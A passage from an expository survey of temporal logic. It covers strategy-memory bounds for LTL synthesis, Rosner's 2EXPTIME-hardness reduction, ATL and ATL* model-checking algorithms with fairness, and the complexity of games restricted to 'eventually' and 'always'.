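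The coalition can win by remembering what it has seen. To state the task in LTL, write Xⁱ for i copies of X in a row, bit for 0 ∨ 1, and ⋀ for "and" over all i from 1 to n:

- asked = F$ ∧ G($ → (XG¬$ ∧ X(bit ∧ X(bit ∧ … )))), with n copies of "bit"
- listed = F(# ∧ ⋀ ((Xⁱ0 ∧ F($ ∧ Xⁱ0)) ∨ (Xⁱ1 ∧ F($ ∧ Xⁱ1))))
- answer = F($ ∧ Xⁿ⁺¹ yes)
- ψₙ = asked → (listed ↔ answer)

The formula "listed" requires a step with # whose next n symbols match, in order, the n symbols after $. Each comparison looks up $ separately, which works because $ occurs only once. Most of the length comes from the chains of X, whose lengths grow from 1 to n. ψₙ has 2n² + 22n + 19 symbols, counting every proposition, connective and operator as one.

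Suppose the coalition has a winning strategy with finitely many memory states. There are 2^n words of n bits, and so 2^(2^n) possible sets of listed words. For each set, the opponent can list exactly the words in that set and then play $. If the strategy has fewer than 2^(2^n) memory states, two different sets must leave it in the same state. Some word belongs to only one of these two sets, and the opponent names that word. The coalition is in the same memory state and sees the same bits in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

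| n | Words of n bits | Memory states needed, 2^(2^n) | Symbols in ψₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 103 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 179 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 | 439 |

The result holds however the strategy is designed, because it counts the situations the strategy has to tell apart. *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) also measures a strategy by the fewest memory states that can implement it. It reports that doubly exponential memory is also the exact requirement for PROMPT-LTL, an extension of LTL in which some events must happen within a fixed number of steps.

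No fixed amount of memory is enough for winning strategies across all formulas, so a program cannot solve synthesis in general by guessing a strategy within a fixed memory limit and checking the resulting system against ψ with ordinary LTL model checking. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) explains why this approach fails for both synthesis and ATL*.

### How large the deterministic automaton must be

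The same list of words gives a lower bound on the size of deterministic automata for LTL formulas. Kupferman and Vardi (2005), in *From Linear Time to Branching Time*, use a formula that is true on a run exactly if the word after the single $ appeared earlier between two # signs. When a deterministic automaton reaches $, its state must record the set of all words that have appeared so far. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer had shown in 1981 that this takes at least 2^(2^n) states on finite words, and the argument also works for infinite runs under any acceptance condition. But the formula's length |ψ| is proportional to n², so the lower bound in terms of |ψ| is only 2^(2^Ω(√|ψ|)) states, where Ω marks a lower bound up to a constant factor. The known upper bound, 2^(2^O(|ψ|)), had no square root.

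Kupferman and Rosenberg's *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata* (2010) closed this gap with a lower bound of 2^(2^Ω(|ψ|)). Their linear-length formula gives every position in a word its own pair of letters, aᵢ for one bit value and bᵢ for the other. To compare position i, the formula only requires that a listed word's aᵢ or bᵢ occurs again somewhere after $, which avoids a chain of i X operators. The alphabet therefore grows with n. They also give a formula over a fixed alphabet, which is slightly longer than linear because it writes a short position number before each bit.

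Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) implemented the formulas in Spot, a software library for LTL and automata, and had to correct them first. As printed, the clause meant to compare the words in the fixed-alphabet formula was true as soon as any # occurred, so it compared nothing. They then computed the smallest deterministic Büchi automata:

| n | 2^(2^n) | Older quadratic formula | Fixed alphabet | Linear formula |
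|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 19 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 106 | 147 | 82 |
| 3 | 256 | 3,057 | 6,206 | 2,240 |
| 4 | 65,536 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |

For n = 3 the computations took between 2.3 and 55 seconds. These formulas are designed to be hard, and systems seldom need to remember an arbitrary set of words to meet an engineer's requirements.

### Turning a computation into a game

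Deciding whether a coalition can win may be easy even when its winning strategies must be large, as in the memory game. Rosner proved that synthesis is 2EXPTIME-hard, which shows that deciding the winner takes doubly exponential time. Vardi dates the result to 1990, and Rosner's doctoral thesis followed in 1992.

The proof starts from alternating Turing machines. An alternating machine has existential and universal states, and in each configuration (the tape contents, head position and state) it can take one of two steps. Acceptance can be described as a game in which an existential player picks the step in existential states and a universal player picks it in universal states. The machine accepts its input if the existential player can force it into an accepting state.

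Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer showed that alternating machines with an exponential amount of tape solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME. In one direction, a machine with 2^n tape cells has at most doubly exponentially many configurations, and a deterministic machine can search through them backwards from the accepting ones. In the other direction, a computation of 2^(2^n) steps can be written as a table with one row per step and one column per tape cell, where each entry depends on three entries in the row above. The existential player claims what an entry and the three above it contain, and the universal player picks one of the three to dispute. This repeats up to the first row, where the claim is checked against the input. The machine only has to store the current row and column numbers, each of which fits in 2^n bits.

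Rosner's reduction turns such a machine and an input into a game with an LTL condition. The coalition writes out the computation one configuration at a time, cell by cell. Each cell takes n bits for its address and one symbol for its contents. At the end of a configuration, the coalition chooses the next step if the state is existential, and the opponent chooses it if the state is universal. The formula must ensure that the coalition writes the computation correctly.

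Consecutive addresses are only about n steps apart, so a formula of polynomial length can compare them with X and require that they count from 0 to 2^n − 1 and start again. Checking a cell against the previous configuration, where the same cell and its two neighbours determine what it should contain, is harder. That configuration lies more than 2^n steps back, too far for a polynomial-length chain of X operators. Alur, La Torre and Madhusudan describe the usual solution in *Playing Games with Boxes and Diamonds*. The formula uses F to find a cell, X to read the bits of its address, and U to ensure that the cells it compares lie in neighbouring configurations.

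Comparing n address bits across such a distance raises a difficulty. If the formula merely required, for each bit, that some cell in the other configuration has the same bit, n different cells could meet the n requirements. Giving the opponent the right to object, a device that Alur, La Torre and Madhusudan also use, gets round this:

1. After the coalition has written a cell, the opponent may claim that its contents are wrong. It can do this only once, and the claim ends the writing.
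2. The formula looks for the cell with the same address in the previous configuration. It compares the addresses bit by bit, as the memory game does with the words before and after $. All n comparisons refer to the same cell, because only one cell carries an objection.
3. A fixed table, which depends only on the machine, lists what three neighbouring cells and the chosen step must produce. If the disputed cell agrees with the table, the coalition wins, and otherwise the opponent does.
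4. If there is never an objection, the coalition wins if an accepting state appears.

If the machine accepts its input, the coalition writes the true computation and makes the existential player's winning choices. Every objection then fails, and the computation reaches an accepting state. If the machine does not accept, the opponent picks universal steps that avoid acceptance forever as long as the coalition writes only true symbols, and objects to the first false one. The coalition therefore has a winning strategy if and only if the machine accepts. A program can construct the game and the formula in polynomial time, so by the time hierarchy theorem, no algorithm for LTL synthesis runs in single-exponential time.

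Determinism was necessary because the system lacked foresight, but letting it see some of the environment's moves before it answers does not lower the bound. *Prompt Delay* (2016) proves that deciding whether some amount of such lookahead suffices is 3EXPTIME-complete, one exponential higher, again by making a player write out numbered tape cells.

### Does the bound make synthesis useless?

Pnueli recalled in 2006 that the result gave synthesis a reputation as intractable and discouraged research on it for a long time. Vardi gives two replies to the objection that a 2EXPTIME problem is hopeless in practice. First, the bound concerns only the worst case. Second, the smallest strategy can itself be doubly exponentially large, in which case designing the system by hand cannot do better.

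Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi develop both points in *Safraless Compositional Synthesis*. On the worst case, they point to MONA, a tool for a second-order logic whose decision problem takes more time than any fixed tower of exponentials. MONA is still useful because hard instances are rare. On size, they argue that comparing synthesis with verification is misleading. Verification seems easier because it takes time linear in the program and exponential only in the specification. But Rosner found specifications for which the number of states in every correct program is doubly exponential in the specification's length. Verifying such a program therefore also takes doubly exponential time, and someone has to write it first.

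The argument counts states, which is its weak point. *Synthesis of succinct systems* objects that a circuit or program can be exponentially smaller than its state space, and asks whether small programs might always exist. In the memory game with n = 10, for example, the winning strategy has about 1.8 × 10^308 states but fits in an array of 1,024 bits (128 bytes), one for each word. The program sets a bit whenever a word appears on the list and looks up one bit at the end. A person can write it in a few lines and see that it is correct, so a huge number of states does not always rule out design by hand. The size argument also applies less well to ATL* model checking than to synthesis, because the user may want only a yes or no, and nobody has to write the strategy down.

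The reply about worst cases has held up better. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi blamed the lack of practical tools on two other problems. Determinization was hard to implement efficiently, and the theory assumed that designers start with a complete specification, which they rarely have. *SemML 2.0* (2026) says LTL synthesis has long been out of reach for applications, but reports that tools which translate formulas into small deterministic automata have won the LTL tracks of the synthesis competition SYNTCOMP since 2018.

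## The completeness theorem for ATL* (1997–2002)

LTL synthesis involves one system and one environment, each of which can set its signals without restriction. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman generalised this game in 1997. Their logics allow any number of agents, any finite model of what those agents can do, and formulas that name the coalition whose abilities they describe. *Alternating Temporal Logic*, their first paper, already stated the main complexity results in its abstract. For synchronous systems, ATL is more expressive than CTL with no increase in model-checking complexity, while model checking is one exponential harder for ATL* than for CTL*. An intermediate version of the work used a different model, in which each agent's move is a set of states and the next state is the only one that all the chosen sets have in common. The 2002 journal version uses the concurrent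 game structures that later researchers adopted, and it contains the proofs.

### What the logics were for

Before 1997 researchers had several separate definitions of what it means for a system to succeed against its environment. Each definition took an ordinary LTL or CTL formula and put the game into the rules for when the formula counts as true. Alur and colleagues moved the game into the formula, so that one model checker can answer questions that used to need their own theories:

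| Problem | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Receptiveness | After any finite run, can the system still make ψ true, whatever the environment does? | AG⟨⟨system⟩⟩ψ |
| Realizability | Can some system make ψ true for every sequence of inputs? | ⟨⟨system⟩⟩ψ, in a model that permits all inputs and outputs |
| Supervisory control | Can a controller keep a machine within its safe states? | ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G safe |

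One of their examples is a railway crossing with two agents, a train and a gate controller, who take turns.

| State | True propositions | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| outside | out | train | outside (stay), asking (request entry) |
| asking | out, request | controller | cleared (grant), outside (deny), asking (delay) |
| cleared | out, grant | train | inside (enter), outside (give up the grant) |
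| inside | in | controller | inside (keep the gate closed), outside (reopen it) |

The CTL formula AG(out → EG out) is true here. It means that a train outside the gate always has some run on which it stays outside, but it leaves open who can bring that run about. ATL formulas can settle this:

- AG((out ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G out): the controller can keep out a train that has no grant.
- AG(out → ¬⟨⟨controller⟩⟩F in): the controller cannot force a train to enter.
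- AG(out → ⟨⟨controller, train⟩⟩F in): the two together can get the train in.

Alur and colleagues call the CTL kind of possibility collaborative and the ATL kind adversarial. The difference matters when engineers assemble a system from parts. If component a satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp in a model with an arbitrary environment, it still does when particular components replace that environment, because its strategy already worked against everything they could do. The CTL formula EFp may not carry over, because the run that reaches p may depend on environment moves that the actual components never make.

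ATL's grammar allows a negation before a quantifier but not between the quantifier and the temporal operator, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬(p U r), "A can make sure that p U r fails", is not an ATL formula. In *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008) proved that ATL formulas built from the standard operators X, G and U cannot express such conditions. ATL needs an extra operator, "release", to express them, while ATL* allows the negation directly.

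### Forcing the next state

The ATL algorithm is the CTL labelling algorithm with a different backward step. For a coalition A and a set of states ρ, let Pre(A, ρ) be the set of states in which the members of A can choose moves that put the next state in ρ, whatever the other agents do. Pre(A, ρ) is the CTL step for EF when A contains all agents, and the CTL step for AF when A is empty.

As before, the algorithm starts with the shortest subformulas. The quantified ones need the following searches:

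- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xf is true in the states of Pre(A, ρ), where ρ is the set of states labelled f.
- For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(f U g), start with the states labelled g. Add every state that is labelled f and belongs to Pre(A, ρ), where ρ is the current set, and repeat until nothing changes. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fg, any state may join.
- For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gf, start with the states labelled f. Remove every state that is not in Pre(A, ρ), where ρ is again the current set, and repeat until nothing changes.

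In the two-process structure, process a controls x, process b controls y, and each variable can change only from false to true. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F(x ∧ y) means that coalition A can make both variables true. The search starts with qxy, and the states it adds depend on the coalition.

| Coalition | Added in round 1 | Added in round 2 | States that satisfy the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | q, qx, qy | none | all four |
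| a alone | qy | none | qy, qxy |
| b alone | qx | none | qx, qxy |
| nobody | none | none | qxy |

With a alone, qy joins because a can switch x while y is already true. State qx cannot join because b can keep y false forever. State q cannot join either, because b can keep y false there too. The system then moves to qx if a switches x and stays in q if a does not.

The "always" formula ⟨⟨b⟩⟩G(x ↔ y) means that b can keep the two variables equal. The search starts with q and qxy. It removes q in the first round, leaving only qxy, because a can make the variables differ whichever move b chooses at q. If b is given the move discussed earlier, "switch y if a switches x in the same step", both of a's replies lead to q or qxy, so q stays in the set and the formula is true at q.

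The searches also produce strategies. In a search for F, every new state has a coalition move that leads to a state found in an earlier round, whatever the other agents do. A coalition that always plays these moves gets closer to the target at each step and needs no memory.

### Linear time for ATL

A direct implementation could recompute Pre once for each state that joins the set, which takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. Alur and colleagues avoid this by turning the simultaneous moves into alternating ones. They keep the model's states and add a node for each combination of moves available to the coalition in each state. The coalition moves from a state to one of these nodes, and the opponents then move from that node to any state that can result.

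For coalition {a} in the two-process structure, there are two such nodes at q, two at qy, and one each at qx and qxy. The new graph has 10 nodes, with 6 edges for the coalition and 9 for the opponents, one for each transition of the original. In general its size is O(m). One backward search then solves the game, using the step for EF at the coalition's nodes and the step for AF at the opponents' nodes, and it examines each edge once, as in CTL.

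ATL model checking therefore takes time O(m·l) for a formula of length l, the same bound as for CTL. The problem is also PTIME-hard, even for the single formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp, because this formula expresses reachability in AND-OR graphs, a standard PTIME-complete problem. In such a graph, one player chooses the next node at the OR nodes and an opponent chooses it at the AND nodes, so the graph is already a turn-based game structure.

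CTL and ATL model checking have the same running time, but CTL appears to need less memory when the formula is fixed. In that case, CTL model checking belongs to NLOGSPACE, the class of problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. To find a path to p, such an algorithm guesses one step at a time and stores only the current state. One path is not enough for ATL, because the coalition must succeed after every reply by its opponents. NLOGSPACE is contained in P, and most researchers believe that it is smaller.

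The bound also depends on what counts as the input, because m grows exponentially with the number of agents. Laroussinie and colleagues studied ATL without fixing the number of agents and found model checking Δ₃ᵖ-complete for concurrent game structures whose description does not list every combination of moves. Δ₃ᵖ contains NP and is contained in PSPACE. For the older model, in which moves are sets of states, the problem is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, a class contained in Δ₃ᵖ.

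### Fairness, between ATL and ATL*

The train in the crossing example cannot guarantee that it will ever enter, because the controller may turn down every request. A designer might reasonably assume that the controller does not do this for ever. Alur and colleagues express such an assumption as a fairness constraint, which selects some moves of one agent in some states. The constraint is enabled in a state where it selects at least one move, and the agent takes it by playing such a move. There are two readings:

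- Weak fairness excludes a run if, from some point on, the constraint is always enabled but the agent never takes it.
- Strong fairness excludes a run if the constraint is enabled infinitely often but the agent takes it only finitely often.

Suppose the constraint selects the controller's grant move in state "asking". Under strong fairness, the train can get in by requesting entry until it gets a grant, then entering. Under weak fairness it cannot, because the controller may deny every request. The run then alternates between "outside" and "asking", and it counts as weakly fair because the constraint is not enabled in "outside".

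ATL with fairness constraints translates into ATL* formulas of a special form. After adding labels for "enabled" and "taken" to the model, a model checker can replace ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ with

⟨⟨A⟩⟩(fair_A ∧ (fair_others → ψ)).

The coalition must respect its own constraints, and it has to achieve ψ only if the others respect theirs. For strong fairness, the coalition's condition and the others' condition are each a conjunction of formulas (GF enabled → GF taken), one for each constraint.

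With w weak constraints, the problem stays PTIME-complete, and the running time is O(m²·w³·l). One counter can cycle through the coalition's constraints and another through the opponents', which leaves a simple condition on how often each counter completes a cycle. Strong constraints are implications, which such counters cannot merge. With strong constraints, the problem is PSPACE-complete, even for a fixed formula, and the running time is m^O(w)·l. If the number of strong constraints is bounded, the problem is again PTIME-complete.

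In closed systems, model checking with strong fairness takes only polynomial time, so here the opponent accounts for the step from PTIME to PSPACE. The result also shows that the doubly exponential worst case of ATL* does not apply to all ATL* conditions. Games avoid it when their conditions, like the formulas above, combine GF conditions with "and", "or" and "not", plus one simple goal.

### The upper bound for ATL*

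ATL* model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete, even for turn-based structures, and PTIME-complete for formulas of bounded length (Theorem 5.6 in the 2002 paper). For the upper bound, Alur and colleagues adapted an algorithm for module checking, the problem of whether a CTL* formula stays true however the environment restricts its own choices.

The algorithm first removes the inner quantifiers. As in Emerson and Lei's procedure for CTL*, it starts with the innermost quantified subformula, evaluates it and replaces it with a new proposition. This leaves formulas ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ in which ψ is an ordinary LTL formula.

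The second step is to describe a strategy as a tree. Given a state q and a strategy for each member of A, the root of the tree is q, and the children of a node are all the states that can come next when the members of A follow their strategies and the others play anything. In the two-process structure, if a keeps x false for one step and then makes it true, the root q has the children q and qy. The child q has the children qx and qxy, and the child qy has only qxy. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at q exactly if some such tree satisfies ψ on every branch.

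The third step is to build a tree automaton that accepts exactly the trees whose branches all satisfy ψ. A tree automaton reads a tree from the root downwards and sends a copy of itself to each child, so it is enough for the copies to follow a deterministic automaton for ψ. By determinization results from work on synthesis, the tree automaton needs at most 2^(2^O(|ψ|)) states. It uses an older acceptance condition, made up of 2^O(|ψ|) Rabin pairs. Each pair consists of a "good" and a "bad" set of states, and a branch is accepting if, for some pair, it visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often.

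The fourth step is to build an automaton for the coalition's options. Its states are the states of the model. In each state, it guesses a combination of moves for A and sends one copy of itself to every state that can result. At q in the two-process structure, with A = {a}, it can choose between {q, qy} and {qx, qxy}. This automaton accepts exactly the trees from step 2, and it is no larger than the model S.

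**Step 5** combines the two automata into a product automaton that tracks a state of each. It accepts a tree if a strategy of A can produce it and all its branches satisfy ψ. It has n = |S|·2^(2^O(|ψ|)) states and r = 2^O(|ψ|) pairs.

The sixth step tests whether the product accepts any tree. Known algorithms, including one from Pnueli and Rosner's work on synthesis, do this in time (n·r)^O(r).

Only the last expression needs some arithmetic. Its base is |S|·2^(2^O(|ψ|)), since r is too small to matter there, and its exponent is 2^O(|ψ|). Raising 2^(2^O(|ψ|)) to that power gives 2^(2^O(|ψ|)) again, as in the synthesis algorithm. Raising |S| to that power gives |S|^(2^O(|ψ|)), and this absorbs the other factor as long as the model has size at least 2. The algorithm repeats the test for every state and every quantifier, which does not change the form of the bound:

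time = |S|^(2^O(|ψ|)).

The bound |S|^(2^O(|ψ|)) equals 2^(log|S| · 2^O(|ψ|)), which is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. If the formula is fixed, the exponent of |S| is constant, so the bound is polynomial in the size of the model.

Schewe warned in *ATL\* Satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-Complete* that the word "polynomial" suggests feasibility here, although the degree of the polynomial is exponential in the length of the formula. If the exponent is exactly 2^|ψ|, the bound for a model of size 1,000 and a formula of length 3 is 1,000^8 = 10^24 steps, while a CTL* check that takes exactly |S|·2^|ψ| steps needs 8,000. Lichtenstein and Pnueli defended the exponential factor in LTL model checking on the ground that it multiplies a running time linear in the size of the model. That defence is much weaker for ATL*, because this bound puts the length of the formula in the exponent of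 the model's size.

### The same proof as a game

Tree automata are a roundabout way to describe what is happening, and later work usually presents the algorithm as a parity game. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli spell out the construction for concurrent game structures. It takes a deterministic parity automaton for ψ and combines it with the model:

1. In a position (q, s), the model is in state q and the automaton in state s. The coalition chooses a combination of moves c.
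2. The game goes to the position (q, s, c), where the opponents choose their moves.
3. The moves together determine the model's next state q′. The automaton reads the propositions true in q′ and moves to its only possible next state s′. The game continues from (q′, s′).
4. Each position has the priority of its automaton state, and the coalition wins if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

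The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(X¬x ∧ XXx), the earlier example of a condition that needs memory, shows how this works. The automaton counts steps. In state 1 it expects x to be false next, and in state 2 it expects x to be true next. After that it stays for ever in "won", which has priority 0, or in "lost", which has priority 1. These are the positions that matter when the model starts in q:

| Position | If a keeps x false | If a switches x to true |
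|---|---|---|
| (q, 1) | (q, 2) or (qy, 2) | (qx, lost) or (qxy, lost) |
| (q, 2) | (q, lost) or (qy, lost) | (qx, won) or (qxy, won) |
| (qy, 2) | (qy, lost) | (qxy, won) |

Process a wins by keeping in (q, 1) and switching in (q, 2) and (qy, 2), so its move in model state q depends on the automaton state. In general, as *Priority Promotion with Parysian Flair* (2021) notes, winning a parity game never requires memory, so the coalition's move can depend on the current position alone. A strategy for the original formula therefore needs to remember only the state of the automaton.

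In the game, the opponents see the coalition's moves before they reply, although in the model everybody moves at once. This does not change the answer, because a strategy for A must succeed on every run that the others' moves can produce, including those on which they happen to find the best reply every time. If the answer is no, the opponents have a winning plan in the game, but they may be unable to follow it in the model because it may depend on seeing A's current move. In state q of the two-process structure, for example, b loses the game for X(x ↔ y), but a can be sure of making the variables differ only if it sees b's move first.

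The product has at most |S|·2^(2^O(|ψ|)) positions. *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) lists two obstacles to solving it, the size of the automaton and its number of priorities. The classical solvers give the same bound as the tree automata, |S|^(2^O(|ψ|)). Solvers found since 2017 have reduced the exponent on |S|.

### The lower bound

For the lower bound, Alur and colleagues reduce LTL realizability to ATL* model checking. Given a set Π of propositions, they build a structure in which two players, the environment (player 1) and the system (player 2), take turns. Each state records which propositions are true and whose turn it is, and that player may move to any combination of truth values. An LTL formula ψ is realizable exactly if ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ψ is true in some state of this structure.

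Here each player sets all the propositions on its turn. A formula that separates inputs from outputs needs a small translation, because one step of the system now takes two steps of the run. Let "turn" be an extra label for the states in which player 2 has to answer. In the translation, an input p stays as it is, an output q becomes Xq, and Xf becomes XXf′, where f′ is the translation of f. The formula f U g becomes (turn → f′) U (turn ∧ g′), so f′ and g′ are checked only in states labeled "turn". The length grows only by a constant factor. The model checker then evaluates ⟨⟨2⟩⟩Xψ′ in a state where it is player 1's turn. The X skips that state's truth values, which are arbitrary.

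The unrealizable formula G(q ↔ Xp) from the discussion of synthesis, with input p and output q, becomes G(turn → (Xq ↔ XXp)). This formula requires player 2's choice of q to match player 1's next choice of p. In the structure for two propositions, which has 8 states and 32 transitions, player 1 can always choose the opposite value for p, so player 2 has no winning strategy.

Rosner had shown that LTL realizability is 2EXPTIME-hard. The reduction also needs the number of propositions, k, to be fixed, because the structure has 2·2^k states and 2·4^k transitions. For k = 3 that is 16 states and 128 transitions, and for k = 20 about 2 million states and 2.2 trillion transitions. If k grew with the input, writing down the structure would take exponential time, and the reduction would not prove 2EXPTIME-hardness. Alur and colleagues therefore rely on the fact that realizability is 2EXPTIME-hard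 even for a fixed number of propositions.

In Rosner's reduction from Turing machines, the coalition writes cell addresses bit by bit, so the propositions only have to encode the machine's alphabet, its states and a few markers. Some fixed alternating machines have a 2EXPTIME-complete acceptance problem, and if the reduction uses one of them, the length of its input affects only the formula. *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (2017) reports a similar result for closed systems, where LTL model checking with a single proposition is as hard as the general problem. Restricting the operators does not remove the hardness either. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023) uses the same reduction from realizability and notes that realizability stays 2EXPTIME-hard without U and its dual, release.

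The structure in the reduction therefore has constant size, and the hardness comes entirely from the formula. Together with the time hierarchy theorem, this means that there is one particular finite game structure on which no algorithm can evaluate every ATL* formula in time 2^p(|ψ|), for any polynomial p. Simplifying the model, as engineers often do to make verification feasible, does not lower this worst case. *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (2017) uses the same technique to prove that a related problem, checking whether an ATL* formula remains true under every restriction of the environment's choices, is 3EXPTIME-hard, again for two-player turn-based structures of fixed size.

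For formulas of bounded length, PTIME-completeness follows from results already proved. The upper bound |S|^(2^O(|ψ|)) is polynomial in |S| when |ψ| is bounded. The problem is PTIME-hard because model checking is PTIME-hard for the ATL formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp, which is also an ATL* formula.

### The logics compared

The following table combines the results of Alur and colleagues with earlier results for closed systems. All the bounds are tight, so each problem is complete for its class. Here m is the number of transitions, l is the length of the formula, and w is the number of fairness constraints.

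| Logic | Joint complexity | Structure complexity | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | PTIME | NLOGSPACE | O(m·l) |
| CTL* | PSPACE | NLOGSPACE | m·2^O(l) |
| ATL | PTIME | PTIME | O(m·l) |
| ATL with strong fairness | PSPACE | PSPACE | m^O(w)·l |
| ATL* | 2EXPTIME | PTIME | m^(2^O(l)) |

Moving from CTL to CTL* makes the running time of model checking exponential in the length of the formula, but the model checker still only looks for one run. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* (2000) gave an algorithm for both logics whose memory use grows only as a power of the logarithm of the model's size. For a fixed formula, model checking CTL* is therefore no harder than model checking CTL.

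Moving from CTL to ATL does not increase the complexity of model checking in the length of the formula, because each quantifier still needs only one linear search. But that search must now account for an opponent, which raises the structure complexity, measured in the size of the model for a fixed formula, from NLOGSPACE to PTIME.

ATL* model checking has to handle both path formulas and an opponent, and the combination takes more time than the two would separately. The exponential-size automaton used for CTL* must be made deterministic, because an opponent could exploit its nondeterministic guesses, and this adds the second exponential. The time to solve the resulting game then grows as m, the size of the game structure, raised to a power that depends on the length of the formula.

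Strong fairness has a higher structure complexity than ATL* in the table because Alur and colleagues count fairness constraints as part of the model. The number of constraints, w, can therefore grow even when the formula is fixed, and the running time is exponential in w. In ATL* the same constraints would be part of the formula, so fixing the formula would also fix their number.

### Related problems and richer logics

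Satisfiability is the question of whether a formula is true in some model, and it is usually harder than model checking. It is EXPTIME-complete for CTL and ATL and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*. For ATL*, researchers knew only that it was 2EXPTIME-hard and solvable in triply exponential time until Schewe proved in 2008 that it is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same complexity as ATL* model checking. His algorithm searches for models whose labels also record the strategies that make each quantified subformula true or false, because an automaton of single-exponential size can check such labels.

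More expressive logics need not be harder to model check either. Alur and colleagues also define game logic, which separates the choice of strategies from the quantifier over runs. Unlike ATL*, it can express that a coalition A has strategies that allow a run on which p is always true and a possibly different run on which q is always true. Model checking for game logic is 2EXPTIME-complete, as for ATL*, and PTIME-complete for formulas of bounded length.

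The alternating-time μ-calculus has only one temporal operator, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X, but its formulas can define a set of states as the smallest or largest solution of an equation. For example, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp describes the smallest set Z that contains all states where p is true and all states from which A can force the next state into Z. Alur and colleagues show that this logic is strictly more expressive than ATL*, yet model checking takes time O((m·l)^(d+1)), where d ≥ 1 measures how deeply smallest and largest solutions alternate. Since d is at most l, the running time is at most singly exponential.

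Every ATL* formula has an equivalent in the μ-calculus, but the known translation makes it doubly exponentially longer, as Schewe notes. A polynomial-time translation cannot exist, because combining it with the μ-calculus algorithm would check ATL* in single-exponential time, contrary to the lower bound. The second exponential in ATL* therefore comes from the brevity of its formulas, which can express in a few symbols conditions that take far longer to write out as explicit rules for winning a game.

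## Simpler formulas and simpler strategies (2003–2019)

ATL* model checking is 2EXPTIME-hard even on one fixed model, so simplifying the model does not remove the worst case. The remaining options are to restrict the path formulas that engineers may write or the strategies that agents may use. Restricting the formulas makes some requirements impossible to express but does not change what the remaining formulas mean. If the strategies are restricted instead, engineers can still write every formula, but the answers can change, because a coalition that needs more memory than the restriction allows counts as unable to succeed.

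### Games with only "eventually" and "always"

For closed systems, restricting the temporal operators lowers the complexity. Deciding whether some run satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete in general, but Sistla and Clarke showed that it is only NP-complete if the formula uses F and G but neither X nor U. In 2003 Alur, La Torre and Madhusudan proved that deciding a game under the same restriction is still 2EXPTIME-complete if F and G may be nested freely. Earlier proofs that games are 2EXPTIME-hard had relied on X and U.

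Their proof follows Rosner's reduction, in which the formula has to find a cell of a Turing machine's tape by its address. With F alone, the formula can only require events to happen in a certain order, at any distance from each other, so the address bits it matches might come from different cells.

Their "matching trick" removes this freedom by putting an address on both sides of each cell's symbol. With four-bit addresses, for example, there are 16 cells, numbered 0 to 15. The symbol of cell i is preceded by the number i in binary, highest bit first, and followed by the number 15 − i in binary, lowest bit first. Each bit position has its own propositions for 0 and 1, and the two addresses use different propositions.

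| Cell | Address before the symbol | Symbol | Address after the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0100 | a₄ | 1101 |
| 5 | 0101 | a₅ | 0101 |
| 6 | 0110 | a₆ | 1001 |

To read cell 5, the formula requires the bits 0, 1, 0, 1 of a first address, then a symbol, then the bits 0, 1, 0, 1 of a second address, in this order. Even a search that takes every bit as early as possible cannot finish the first address before cell 5:

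- The highest bit is 0 in cell 0.
- The next bit is 1 for the first time in cell 4.
- The bit after that is 0 in cell 4 as well.
- The lowest bit has to be 1, but in cell 4 it is 0, so the search must go on to cell 5.

The symbol therefore comes from cell 5 or a later one. The second addresses count upwards in the same way when read backwards from the end of the list, so the symbol must also come from cell 5 or an earlier one, which leaves only a₅. The formula needs just one F for each bit and one for the symbol.

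The trick can also be used to number the machine's successive configurations, as well as its cells, but polynomially many bits can number only exponentially many configurations. This is enough to show that games are EXPSPACE-hard when F may occur inside F but F and G may not occur inside each other. EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory, lies between EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME. A known algorithm matches this lower bound.

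A proof of 2EXPTIME-hardness needs doubly exponentially many configurations, which are too many to number. The coalition instead labels them 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the opponent may stop the writing after any configuration to claim that the last one is wrong. The formula only has to compare the last two. It finds the last but one, with label j, because label j + 1 still follows but label j + 2 never does:

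F(j ∧ … ∧ F(j + 1) ∧ ¬F(j + 2))

Since ¬F means the same as G¬, this formula has a G inside an F, and that nesting accounts for the step from EXPSPACE to 2EXPTIME.

| Conditions allowed | Does some run satisfy the condition? | Can the coalition enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "or" and "not" over Fp and GFp | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| F inside F, with "and" and "or", but F and G not inside each other | NP-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
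| the same with X added | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| F and G freely nested | NP-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| all of LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Which features of a formula raise the complexity class of the problem depends on whether the system faces an opponent. Adding X raises it only for closed systems, and nesting F and G raises it only for games.

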